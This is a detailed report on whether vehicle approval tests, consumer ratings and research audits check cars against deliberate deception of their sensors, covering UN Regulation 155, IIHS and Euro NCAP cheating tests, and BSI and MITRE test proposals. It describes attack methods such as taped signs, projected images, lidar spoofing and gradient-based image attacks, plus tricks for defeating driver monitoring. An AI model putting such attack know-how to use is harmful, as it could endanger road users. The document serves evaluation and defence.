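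It is harder to decide what counts as a failure. The manufacturer has to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations and could argue that a tracking laser at the roadside isn't one, though it would have a weaker case with tape on a sign. The regulation also compares the system with human drivers, which would count against a car that braked for a picture most people would ignore.

Attacks that work only some of the time would cause further disputes. Under guidance proposed for the UN regulation, a manufacturer would repeat any confirmatory test that appeared to show a failure, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). If the manufacturer's result differed from the assessor's, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps. If an attack worked half the time, a single repeat would contradict the assessor's result half the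 time, even if both sides had tested correctly.

Assessors are legally free to stage an attack, but that is not evidence that any has done so. Ciuffo and colleagues explain at length how authorities select tests, but give no example that involves an attacker. The best evidence would be in the approval files. In the regulation's model report, the technical service lists the scenarios it selected, its reasons, the test conditions and the results, so a test with an altered sign should appear there. The shorter assessment that the authority attaches to the approval certificate also lists the selected scenarios. The certificate template mentions documents that "can be obtained upon request", but does not specify who may request them.

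## Penetration testing under UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 addresses deliberate attacks, unlike the tests for speed-limit displays, emergency braking and driverless vehicles, which are based on ordinary traffic. It requires carmakers to protect their vehicles against "cyber threats", and an approval authority or its technical service must test a vehicle before the authority approves the type. The EU rules for driverless vehicles also rely on this regulation for security. If any official test includes an attack on perception, it is most likely to be the test under this regulation.

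The regulation covers road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that runs a function such as braking. It became mandatory in the EU for new car types in July 2022 and for all new car registrations in July 2024, according to *Cyber Security regulation*, by Flix, Luján and Elpuente (2022). All three work for IDIADA, a Spanish company that acts as a technical service.

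### From certificate to approval

Under the current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures it uses to find, rate and treat threats. These procedures must cover development, production and the years vehicles remain on the road after production ends. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

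The manufacturer then carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. It must consider every threat listed in an annex to the regulation and any other relevant risk, including risks from the vehicle's interactions with external systems. It chooses proportionate measures to protect against the risks it finds, and the regulation calls these measures mitigations. The annex lists standard mitigations, but if none is suitable or sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. Finally, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that the mitigations are effective (paragraph 7.3.6).

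The assessor, who may work for the authority or a technical service, checks the documents and then tests a vehicle. The assessor must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not fully assessed the risks, has not protected the vehicle against a risk it identified, or has not tested its protections sufficiently.

### Implemented or effective

Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the assessor to verify by testing that the manufacturer "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented". The assessor tests a sample of these measures, alone or with the manufacturer, and must focus on risks that the risk assessment rates as high, though not only on those. The paragraph does not specify a number of tests, a target or a method, so it does not require a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would.

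On a literal reading, the manufacturer tests whether a protection works, while the assessor tests whether it is present. Suppose a manufacturer documents coded lidar pulses as its protection against false returns. An assessor could measure the pulses, find that they are coded and record the protection as implemented. But Sato and colleagues' second laser attack also worked on lidars with coded pulses, and only a test with a similar laser would reveal that weakness.

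Italy's approval authority reads the paragraph less narrowly. Under its own procedure, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), the technical service's physical tests should check how effective the protections are. An Italian assessor would therefore have grounds to use the laser.

### Is an altered sign a cyber threat?

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a lidar fits this definition fairly easily, because it acts directly on an electronic component. Tape on a speed-limit sign is harder to fit, since it changes only a piece of metal beside the road. But the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A car that speeds up because of a taped sign could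 harm someone.

The annex's list of threats does not name cameras, radar or lidar. The closest entries cover interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of the latter is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor. For falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources.

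The magnet is a useful precedent for including perception attacks because, like a laser, it gives a working sensor a false signal without altering any software. But an attacker has to reach the car to use a magnet, which isn't necessary for a roadside attack. A manufacturer could reasonably include altered signs in its risk assessment or leave them to its safety engineers.

### How an attack could reach the test

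An attacker could project the image of a pedestrian onto a motorway to make cars brake hard. Four things would normally have to happen before an assessor tested a car against this attack.

1. The manufacturer lists the attack. The annex does not mention it, so it would have to count as another relevant risk.
2. The manufacturer rates the risk as high. Engineers usually weigh how serious the harm would be against how easily someone could cause it. Hard braking on a motorway could kill, but the manufacturer might point to the lack of confirmed attacks and give the risk a low rating.
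3. The manufacturer documents a protection, such as software that brakes only if the radar also detects something. For interference with sensors, the annex's standard protection is security controls on systems with remote access. These would not stop a projector, so the manufacturer would have to find its own solution.
4. The assessor includes that protection in the sample.

If the manufacturer does not list the attack, or documents no protection against it, the assessor has no measure to verify. A low risk rating makes a test less likely but does not rule it out, because the sample may include lower risks. Under the Italian procedure, a manufacturer can also argue that a negligible risk needs no protection.

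The odds fall quickly even if no single step is unlikely. Suppose half of all manufacturers list the attack, half of those rate it high, and half of those document a protection. If assessors then test half of the high-risk protections, the share of manufacturers that face a test is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%

These figures are invented and leave out tests of lower risks, but the selection would work the same way with other numbers. The few cars tested would come from manufacturers that had taken the attack seriously, not from those that had never thought of it.

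If a car relies on cameras and its file does not mention deceptive images, an assessor who notices can still refuse approval by arguing that the risk assessment is not exhaustive. That refusal would be harder to defend than one over a threat that the annex lists by name. The manufacturer could also respond by adding the attack to its file with a low rating and a short explanation, and the car might still never be tested with projected images.

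### Two days of testing in Italy

The Italian procedure sets a maximum duration for each step in approving a vehicle type.

| Step | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Check the management system certificate | 2 days |
| Review the documents | 3 days |
| Prepare the assessment and tests | 2 days |
| Assess the vehicle type on site | 3 days |
| Repeat tests on the vehicle | 2 days |
| Write the report | 2 days |
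| Communicate the findings | 1 day |
| Issue the approval certificate | 2 days |

Physical tests therefore take at most 2 of the 17 days. The audit of the management system can take another 21 days and involves no vehicle tests.

The technical service chooses from physical tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already run, and has them repeated under its supervision at the manufacturer's site or an accredited laboratory. It bases the choice on the risk analysis and the earlier results, with particular attention to the threats in the annex. This adds a fifth condition to the four above, that the manufacturer or a laboratory must already have tried the attack.

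If the manufacturer's file included a test with altered signs like Wang and colleagues', an Italian technical service could repeat it in a morning. A laser attack on a moving car would take much more preparation and equipment.

The assessor also scores the vehicle type on a checklist of eight requirements, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The car passes if the repeated tests were satisfactory, no requirement scores zero and the average is at least 1.7. That average requires 14 of the 16 points, so a car can pass with only one point on two of the requirements. The requirements include the risk assessment and the manufacturer's own testing. An assessor who found that both neglected the cameras could take a point off each and still approve the car.

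The team needs a cybersecurity expert with an engineering or architecture degree, five years at a technical service, thorough knowledge of the regulation and relevant standards, and at least 40 hours of specialised training. The listed qualifications do not include experience of attacking systems or knowledge of machine vision. However, the procedure expects outside experts to help with the tests in most cases, and they could provide this experience and knowledge.

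The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili gives manufacturers a small incentive to use independent testers. In its audit of the management system, it adds one point to the total if an outside company carried out the tests. With 14 questions, this raises the average by about 0.07, which matters only to a manufacturer close to the pass mark.

### What security testers usually target

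IDIADA's approach is similar to the Italian one. Flix and colleagues write that once the manufacturer has defined its protections and tests, the technical service can witness or perform "some of the proposed tests" and judge whether the protections are sufficient. They recommend that the engineers responsible have more experience in auditing than in testing. They do not say how many tests IDIADA runs, how long the tests take or which parts of the car they target, and they describe no test on a camera, radar or lidar. The paper dates from 2022, the year the EU rules took effect, so practice may have changed since.

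In *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity Validation*, Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues (2023) found that the industry regards components such as ECUs, the vehicle's onboard computers, as the primary target for testing, although connected and automated driving technology is attracting more attention. Testers borrow many of their methods and tools from security testing of company networks.

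The main engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, also leaves the details open. Like other international standards, it recommends broad methods such as vulnerability scanning, penetration testing and fuzz testing (sending a system large amounts of malformed data to see whether it fails). The suggested checks include whether a debugging port is exposed, whether communications are encrypted, and whether the computer has a secure start-up mechanism that blocks tampered software.

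Some of these checks could apply to a camera, since it contains a computer that an intruder might break into. But an attacker who holds a doctored sign in front of the lens does not need to break into that computer. So a technical service could truthfully report that it had tested the camera's security even if it had never shown the camera a deceptive image.

The survey by Roberts and colleagues covers attacks on cameras, radar and lidar as a subject of academic research. Researchers in this field work mostly in detailed simulations and increasingly on proving grounds. They favour white-box tests, partly because the effects of an attack on a neural network are hard to understand from outside. To use the same methods, a technical service would need the manufacturer to give it access to the internals of its own or its supplier's perception software.

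### Published test methods

China is not a party to the UN agreement behind Regulation 155, but it has published more specific test methods. Roberts and colleagues list national standards for on-board information systems, charging systems and the gateways that connect a car's internal networks. They cover the security of hardware, software, stored data and communications, including whether an outsider can read the wiring design from a circuit board or tamper with data. None of the tests the survey describes involves deceiving a perception sensor.

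International work on more detailed methods was at an early stage when the survey was written. An ISO group had proposed a project on verifying and validating vehicle cybersecurity, and SAE was preparing a document on security tests for hardware and software. A related ISO/SAE proposal would define levels of assurance and attack feasibility, which could help assessors compare how different manufacturers rate the same attack.

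Regulation 155 has a companion "interpretation document", which explains the purpose of each requirement and the evidence a manufacturer could offer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations amended the document in 2023, drawing on workshops in which approval authorities discussed how to apply the regulation. The Italian checklist, based on an earlier version, suggests that manufacturers show what they tested and why, who tested it, how, and what counted as a pass. A manufacturer could use this format to report a sticker test as easily as an attack on a wireless connection.

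In spring 2026, countries were discussing several amendments to the regulation and its guidance, covering subjects such as converted vehicles, equipment with negligible security risk and the companies that operate automated vehicles. The United Kingdom proposed changing the threat annex to cover operators, because a hacked operator could send a vehicle unauthorised requests. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries include no proposal to add attacks on cameras, radar or lidar.

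### Cameras from suppliers

Carmakers often buy perception systems from specialists such as Mobileye, but only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The manufacturer has to identify the risks its suppliers create and pass security requirements on to them. If a camera supplier has tested its product against altered signs, the assessor will probably learn of this only if the carmaker puts the results in its file.

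Approving components separately might make this more direct. In April 2026 the United Kingdom presented a concept for approving electronic devices first and their installation in vehicles second. Japan asked whether the concept could include equipment that is already part of the basic vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If it included such equipment, an assessor could examine a camera without waiting for a particular car, but testing the camera alone would not show whether the car's radar or map corrected the camera's mistakes.

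### Duties after approval

After approval, manufacturers must keep watching for new threats and checking whether their protections still work. When a vulnerability requires a response, they must deal with it within a reasonable time. They report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks, and the authority can demand improvements.

These duties could give published research more influence than it had in 2020, when McAfee's tape attack led to no announced fix for existing cars. Today, a manufacturer covered by the regulation would have to assess such a finding if it counted as a cyber threat. The manufacturer could still conclude that the risk was too low to require action.

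The vehicle must also provide data that help investigators analyse attempted and successful cyberattacks. The Italian checklist gives event logs, diagnostic codes and operating data as examples. These could reveal an intruder on the car's network. But like the rules for driverless vehicles, the regulation does not explicitly require the car to keep its lidar data, so a laser attack could go unrecognised.

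### Confidential files

A manufacturer's approval file must describe its protections, its tests and their outcomes, and the results of its risk assessment. The manufacturer may keep further material on its own premises, open to inspection at the time of approval. The assessor must keep manufacturers' and suppliers' trade secrets confidential. Flix and colleagues add that assessors auditing the management system see the most sensitive documents only when they visit the company.

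Approval authorities in other countries have better access than the public. An authority must upload each approval and its supporting documents to a secure UN database within 14 days, and other authorities can study them there and raise objections. Before granting its first approval, an authority must also upload its assessment methods and the minimum performance it expects. Italy has made its procedure public, while the Dutch authority, RDW, supplies its rules for technical services on request.

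Public documents do not show whether a technical service has ever put tape on a sign, projected an image of a pedestrian or aimed a laser at a lidar for an approval under Regulation 155. Such tests may have taken place without any public example, because the results would normally go into these confidential files. Some technical services may have capable sensor laboratories and use them regularly.

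There is also a good reason to keep results secret, since a report that a certain pattern fools a certain car model would help attackers until the manufacturer fixed the problem. But an authority could still publish its methods. It could state that its assessors use altered signs or false lidar returns without naming a car or revealing a pattern, much as the Italian procedure gives the time allowed for tests without describing any particular vehicle.

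### The case for sampling

Flix and colleagues doubt that anyone could define a specific cybersecurity test when specialists discover new threats every day, and they argue that predefined tests would not ensure security. The history of other vehicle tests supports their argument. Manufacturers could prepare for a published list of attacks, just as they can design braking systems for standard dummies. The list would also take years to amend, while attackers could change their methods immediately.

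Cars differ too much for a single list of tests. For example, an attack on lidar is irrelevant to a car without lidar. Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible to have one standard procedure for the whole vehicle and its whole life, because the systems are complex and each large manufacturer has its own procedures. The manufacturer knows its design best, so it makes sense to start from its risk assessment and use the few test days on the risks that could do the most harm.

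Sampling also encourages manufacturers to be honest about protections that the assessor never tests. If a file lists 100 protections and 5 do not work, an assessor who tests 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one that fails. Few manufacturers would want to take that risk when a failure could delay a new model.

This argument is convincing for attacks through wireless connections, ports and software updates. The annex lists many of them, so a manufacturer can't easily leave them out, and security specialists have long experience looking for them. But the 42% applies only to protections in the file. If an attack is missing from the file, testing all 100 protections would not reveal the car's weakness to it.

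The ratings for perception attacks are also uncertain, because researchers have tested few production cars and their results vary widely. Wang and colleagues rarely managed to hide a sign, but Ma and colleagues' false signs nearly always worked. A manufacturer that knew only the first result could honestly rate altered signs as low risk, and an assessor would need to know the second to challenge that rating.

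## Consumer tests that deliberately try to cheat the car

Unlike approval authorities, some consumer organisations publish both the tricks they try on cars and the results. Most of these tricks are meant to fool the systems that monitor the driver, but they show how a rating programme can test a car by trying to deceive it.

ADAC, the German motoring club, and Thatcham Research have both tested keyless entry systems for relay theft, in which one device picks up the radio signal of a key inside a house and a second device repeats it beside the car. The car then unlocks as if the owner were standing next to it. Relay theft closely resembles a perception attack because the thief breaks no code and alters no software, but relays a genuine signal that makes the key seem closer than it is. The result is easy to judge, because the car either opens and starts or it doesn't. Testers can also publish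 the result without explaining how to build the device.

### Foil, cheesecloth and an ankle weight

IIHS rates how well cars prevent misuse of partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Many of these cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road and sensors in the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it. A driver who wants to look at a phone has a reason to fool both.

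IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) lists simple equipment: black foil backed with felt, a baseball cap, cheesecloth, a five-pound ankle weight and a foam block the size of a smartphone. The foil covers the driver camera. The cheesecloth hangs over the cap and hides the driver's face, but is thin enough to see through. The weight goes on the steering wheel, where it can imitate the pull of a hand.

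IIHS tries the foil and the cheesecloth before and after the driver switches the system on. In one version, the driver reaches the speed limit, or 45 mph on a test track, switches on the automation and waits at least five seconds before draping the cloth over the cap. The test ends when the system switches off or gives an alert, or after ten seconds without either. At 45 mph, the car travels about 200 metres in those ten seconds. IIHS runs each test three times. Between runs, the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it and starts again, so that nothing carries over.

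A system should not switch on under these conditions, or should give an alert if it is already on. None of the 14 systems in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) met all the driver-monitoring requirements. Ford's two systems came closest. They gave an alert immediately when the tester covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system did not respond to the covered camera or the covered face. The Mercedes-Benz had no driver camera, but both it and the BMW could detect when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

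The ratings also cover what happens when a driver ignores the car's reminders. The system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. It should add a third kind or start slowing the car before 20 seconds, and it must start slowing the car by 35 seconds. When a test driver looked away and held the foam block in both hands, Lexus's Teammate system gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

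The table counts the ratings that IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives for these categories and overall.

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The overall rating does not reliably show how easily a driver can fool a system. Ford's systems did best on driver monitoring but rated poor overall, partly because of how they handled seat belts and other safety features. General Motors' Super Cruise rated marginal overall despite a poor result for driver monitoring.

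These results are also fairly old. They cover models from 2021 to 2024, and the two Tesla systems ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. IIHS reported that some manufacturers were already changing their systems through software updates, and Harkey said that updates might be enough for some of the fixes. This is encouraging, because a manufacturer can respond to a bad result without redesigning the car.

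IIHS was concerned with cheating by ordinary owners. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked the driver's attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. Ordinary owners are the people most likely to cheat the system, so a tester doesn't need to imagine a skilled adversary.

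The same protocol requires good conditions for the sensors that face the road. The windscreen and the area around the radar must be clean, the weather must be fair, and the car may not drive into a low sun. IIHS has good reason to require this, because a poor view of the road could switch off the automation and spoil a test of the driver camera. But as a result, these tests do not show how the car responds to attacks from outside.

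### Euro NCAP's checks on the driver

Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately from its star rating. Under Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car gets up to 100 points for the assistance it provides (V), up to 100 for keeping the driver engaged (D) and up to 100 for safety backup when something goes wrong (S). The final score is

min(V, D) + S

Only the smaller of the first two scores counts, so a car can't make up for weak driver monitoring with good steering assistance. A car with V = 90, D = 60 and S = 85 gets 145 points, which earns a "good" grade. If its driver engagement score were also 90, it would get 175 points and a "very good" grade, which requires 160.

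Some of these rules make the tricks in the IIHS tests less useful. A car can earn five points for detecting hands on the wheel, but not if it relies only on turning force, which an ankle weight might mimic. To qualify for the 20 points for detecting distraction, a car must also prevent assisted driving from starting while the driver camera is completely blocked. If the camera becomes blocked during the drive, the assistance must switch off within ten seconds.

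Physical checks of a blocked camera are more limited. In Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver grips the top of the steering wheel for at least ten seconds to block a camera in the instrument cluster. If the camera is elsewhere, such as in the rear-view mirror, the laboratory skips this test unless the manufacturer has stated that some other obstruction disables the system.

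In the other driver-monitoring tests, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. People wear these for ordinary reasons, so the tests mainly check natural robustness. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the system to keep working when the driver wears a face mask. If a hat or dark sunglasses stop it from working, the car only has to tell the driver so within ten seconds. The manufacturer shows in a dossier that the system copes with the full list of drivers and obstructions, and the laboratory checks a sample.

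Drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points in the star rating before 2026, whereas driver monitoring is now worth 25, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*.

The seat-belt test is closer to deliberate cheating, because some drivers silence the seat-belt reminder without wearing the belt properly. Euro NCAP's *Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) offers five points to cars that detect this, divided between three cases: only the buckle is fastened, the whole belt runs behind the driver's back, or only the diagonal part does. The car must give a warning within 30 seconds. The test currently covers only the driver's seat, but Euro NCAP may add other seats and other forms of misuse in 2029.

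Euro NCAP tells manufacturers that the test driver will wear close-fitting clothes, but doesn't specify the type of clothing or the driver's size, so that manufacturers don't tune their systems to one combination. The protocol still describes the trick and sets a clear pass mark.

### Covering the sensors that face the road

Euro NCAP also interferes with outward-facing sensors in its assisted-driving tests. The laboratory covers each camera, radar and lidar that the assistance relies on, one at a time, and checks whether the car detects the obstruction. This check is worth 25 of the 100 points for safety backup. A car with 160 points would drop two grades, from "very good" to "moderate", if it lost those 25 points.

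Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) specifies the materials for blocking a car's sensors. The laboratory covers a front radar with a 20 cm square of the absorbent foam used in the skirts of the standard dummy car. The foam weakens the signal by about 50 decibels, to roughly a hundred-thousandth of its power. A piece of dark plastic is enough to block a camera behind the windscreen. The laboratory must be able to cover a sensor within two seconds while the car is moving. Thatcham Research does this by hand, while the test companies UTAC and IDIADA use motorised devices. Euro NCAP agreed the method with manufacturers and suppliers at a workshop.

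The laboratory covers each sensor in three situations: before the car starts, while it is moving with the assistance off, and while the assistance is on. In the third situation, a car earns most of the points if the assistance switches off within two minutes, and the rest if a visual warning appears within five. For cameras and lidars, the laboratory repeats the tests with half the field of view covered, choosing the left or right side at random.

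Euro NCAP introduced these tests because sensors age, get damaged or become blocked in bad weather. Like the EU's valet-parking tests, they don't give the car a false picture of the road.

The test is more relevant to attacks that blind a sensor, but its time limit is too long for those. Sato and colleagues' lidar attack hid objects for about 5.4 seconds, the time the vehicle took to travel 90 metres at 60 km/h. A car that needed two minutes to notice a covered lidar would earn full marks for reaction time but have no defence against such an attack.

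Cars with backup sensors can take a more demanding test. If a manufacturer declares that losing a sensor does not affect speed control, the laboratory covers that sensor and drives the car at a stationary dummy car. The test speed is the highest at which the car avoided the dummy with all its sensors working. A car that stops has shown that it can avoid the dummy using its other sensors. This is useful evidence that it could withstand an attack that disables the radar, for example. It is weaker evidence that the car could withstand false radar returns, because the software then has to choose which sensor to rely on.

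The rest of the grading uses real signs and standard targets. A car can earn five points for adjusting its speed to a new limit in time, which requires slowing before it reaches the sign. It can also earn 0.6 points each for responding to stop signs and to traffic lights while using adaptive cruise control. The protocol includes no altered signs, projected images or false sensor signals.

ANCAP (2025), which rates cars for Australia and New Zealand, reuses some Euro NCAP content with permission in a published protocol. If Euro NCAP developed a test of altered signs, other rating programmes could similarly adopt it instead of inventing their own.

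### What carries over to perception attacks

Rating organisations already know how to deceive a car's sensors. An engineer at the test centre HORIBA MIRA told Auto Express that the foam targets in braking tests contain metal plates or shavings so that radar detects them as real vehicles. Choosing a false object that gives a fair and useful result is harder than making one.

The cheating tests are practical partly because a trick works the same way on every car. Foil blocks any driver camera, whatever its software, so a car that doesn't react to it is clearly at fault. A car that does react will probably also react to tape or a sticky note, so fixing the tested weakness fixes many untested ones.

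A pattern designed to fool a neural network has neither advantage. Its effect depends on the software, as the rooftop tests suggested. If a car reads the sign correctly, it may be robust, or the stickers may have been wrong for its software. Fixing the weakness to one pattern may also leave the car vulnerable to others.

This makes it hard to compare cars fairly. If a laboratory uses one pattern for all of them, the car whose software most resembles the model used to design the pattern may score worst. A separate pattern for each car would test each one more thoroughly but make the scores harder to compare. IIHS avoids this problem by testing every driver camera with the same foil.

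Publishing an attack on a car's perception also carries different risks from publishing a trick that a driver can use. IIHS can print a photograph of a weight on a steering wheel because the trick is obvious and requires access to the car. A driver who uses it can still kill other people, but is in danger too. A working pattern that hides stop signs from cars would let a stranger endanger many of them without being in one, and some owners might never receive a fix.

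These objections apply mainly to patterns optimised on a computer. A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign is as cheap and easy to describe as cheesecloth over a baseball cap, and the pass mark could be just as clear. McAfee has already published the trick, so using it in a consumer test would reveal little that is new. The test would also be undemanding, since the tape already failed to fool newer Teslas in 2020.

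## Proposals for an adversarial perception test

A single published trick, such as the taped speed-limit sign, is only a starting point for a test. Since 2021, researchers at European public bodies, a German pilot project and an American research organisation have worked on broader tests. Their designs differ mainly in how much the tester knows about the car's software and how long the tester searches for a weakness.

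### Checks throughout a model's life

An early official proposal came from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues recommended that manufacturers check the security and robustness of their AI models throughout the models' lives. A single check during development isn't enough, because updates and new training data can change how a model behaves.

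One of their hypothetical attacks shows why. An attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Passing cars stop and report something odd, and the manufacturer's staff teach the software not to stop for such signs. After the next update, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the T on real stop signs into an H. A test before approval would not have found this weakness, because the later update introduced it.

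Dede and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They trained a sign detector on pictures of German roads and added a sticker-like patch to the image of a "keep right" sign. The detector read the altered sign as "priority road". They altered only the digital image, so the result does not show that a printed sticker would work.

They write that companies should consider penetration tests and red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, to check for weaknesses specific to AI. They don't propose a number of trials, a pass mark or an organisation to run the tests.

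### The 2024 audit proposal

Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who included three of the 2021 authors and Seiniger of Germany's highway research institute, developed this general advice into an outline of an audit. Before the audit, they would assess which threats are likely, partly by using their four-step scale for how concretely researchers have demonstrated each threat.

| Level | What researchers have demonstrated | Example |
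|---|---|---|
| I | A flaw in a kind of algorithm that cars use, on an unrelated task | Face detection |
| II | A flaw in such an algorithm on a driving task | Sign classification on a computer |
| III | The same flaw in a vehicle or test rig, under safe conditions | An altered sign on a closed track |
| IV | A reported vulnerability in a car on the road | An attack in traffic |

The scale helps prevent alarm over laboratory results, but it measures research progress more than danger. An attack may stay at level II because it doesn't work on cars, or because nobody has funded a test on one. A level III result applies only to the car tested. The incidents that Fernández Llorca and colleagues place at or near level IV were probably not attacks.

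The audit itself has three criteria:

- whether the model's design is sound, including its data, its methods and the reasons for them
- whether the model is robust when it works as part of the larger system
- whether any defences work within that system

An auditor testing a sign reader would first check how the manufacturer trained it, then show it altered signs, and finally try to get past any defence the manufacturer had added against them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the last step less priority. They include it for completeness and expect it to become more relevant if attacks become more common. That seems too cautious, because a defence may stop only the attack it was built for, and they themselves warn that many published defences give a false sense of security.

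### What the auditor knows and may change

Fernández Llorca and colleagues want the auditor to have full, white-box access to the car's software to study the worst case, even though real attackers would probably not have it. Since the auditor's access would reveal the manufacturer's work, they want a trustworthy, independent third party to carry out the audit confidentially.

The auditor also has to decide how much an attacker may change. Researchers often measure this by comparing the original image x with the altered image x′, pixel by pixel:

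L₀ = the number of pixels that differ

L∞ = the largest difference in any one pixel

A black sticker covers few pixels but changes them completely, so it has a small L₀ and a large L∞. A faint tint over the whole sign has a large L₀ and a small L∞. An auditor who limits only L₀ therefore leaves stickers almost unrestricted, and limiting only L∞ does the same for tints. Neither number is much use for lidar, where the attacker has to add points that form a consistent object.

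Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on a threat model of this kind for autonomous cars. This gap is serious because the limit on the attacker largely determines the test result. If the limit allowed an attacker to paint over the sign, for example, no car would pass.

The audit should include both targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, and untargeted ones, which aim for any wrong answer. Making a car read a 50 speed limit sign as 80 is a targeted attack. It is harder than making the car read anything except 50, but potentially more harmful, since an untargeted attack might only produce a harmless reading of 40.

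Afterwards, the auditor would report which attacks were used and why, their settings, and the model's accuracy with and without an attack. A stronger alteration should succeed more often, and a very strong one should reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. If either doesn't happen, the attack may have been badly run.

### A German pilot with measured results

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) tried out part of such an audit with ZF, a car-parts supplier, and TÜViT, a security-testing company in the TÜV Nord group. Vasilios Danos of TÜViT told TÜV Nord (2022) that the usual criteria for car software are hard to apply to AI, because nobody can be sure what an AI system has learned.

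The AIMobilityAuditPrep project drew up 50 requirements. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team tried out three of them. The team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic sign assistant because it was simple to test and easy to attack. Collision avoidance matters more for safety, but testing it would have required more resources.

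The team trained a standard neural network to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign. It was more than 99% accurate on ordinary images, according to von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*. The auditors then required performance to stay within an "allowed worst-case error", which they set at an accuracy above 90%.

| Test | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 2,580 | 2,031 | 78.7% | Failed |
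| Digital attack | 2,580 | 552 | 21.4% | Failed |

The attack, called projected gradient descent, alters an image in small steps. At each step, it calculates which change would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and keeps the total alteration within a fixed limit. The attack did far more damage than the rain, which is good evidence that a rain test can't replace an attack test.

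The exact figure of 21.4% is less informative. Alagarswamy and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 but don't state its unit or the number of steps. If each pixel could change by 30% of its full range, a well-run attack should have reduced the network's accuracy to close to chance, which is about 2% for 43 signs. The network may therefore be weaker than it appears from this figure.

The same network passed the other two requirements, even though it misread almost four in five attacked images. The auditors inspected the code and confirmed that the training and test images were separate. They also used a method that highlights which parts of an image influence a decision, and found that the network relied on the sign rather than the background.

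The requirement also allows the worst case to be either bad weather or an attack, so a manufacturer could propose heavy rain and avoid being tested under attack. The auditors used rain first and the attack as an alternative.

Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's limits. They tested a classifier they had built themselves, without the detector that finds signs in a camera image. They chose the 90% mark only as an example, and they consider physical attacks a larger threat than the digital one they used.

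### Progress since the pilot

Von Twickel, who works for BSI, outlined a follow-up project called AIMobilityAudit in June 2023. It was to apply the requirements to industry-grade systems, test current defences and produce a technical guideline for approving vehicles. Such a guideline could plausibly make its way into official tests because, according to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the agency already exchanges information with the KBA, Germany's approval authority.

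The outcome appears more modest. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes it as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. That could be useful to auditors, but it falls short of a guideline on which attacks to try or what counts as a pass.

In February 2026, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* still listed a standard robustness benchmark as future work. It proposed a test protocol that would state the attacker's knowledge and access, the size of the permitted change and the defences under test. The results would include how often the attack worked and how many attempts the attacker needed.

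### Searching for a weakness

Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had already built a test around that idea. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022), Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues argue that giving every car the same fixed tests is misleading when there is an attacker, because one defence may do better than another on those tests and still be easier to defeat with a new attack. The tester should therefore try to defeat each defence individually and measure how hard that is.

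The method was demonstrated on a simulated car approaching a stop sign. The attacker could print a pattern on the sign and change its height and tilt in three directions, but couldn't alter its shape or tamper with the car's data. The attacker knew how one of the car's object detectors worked because that detector was publicly available.

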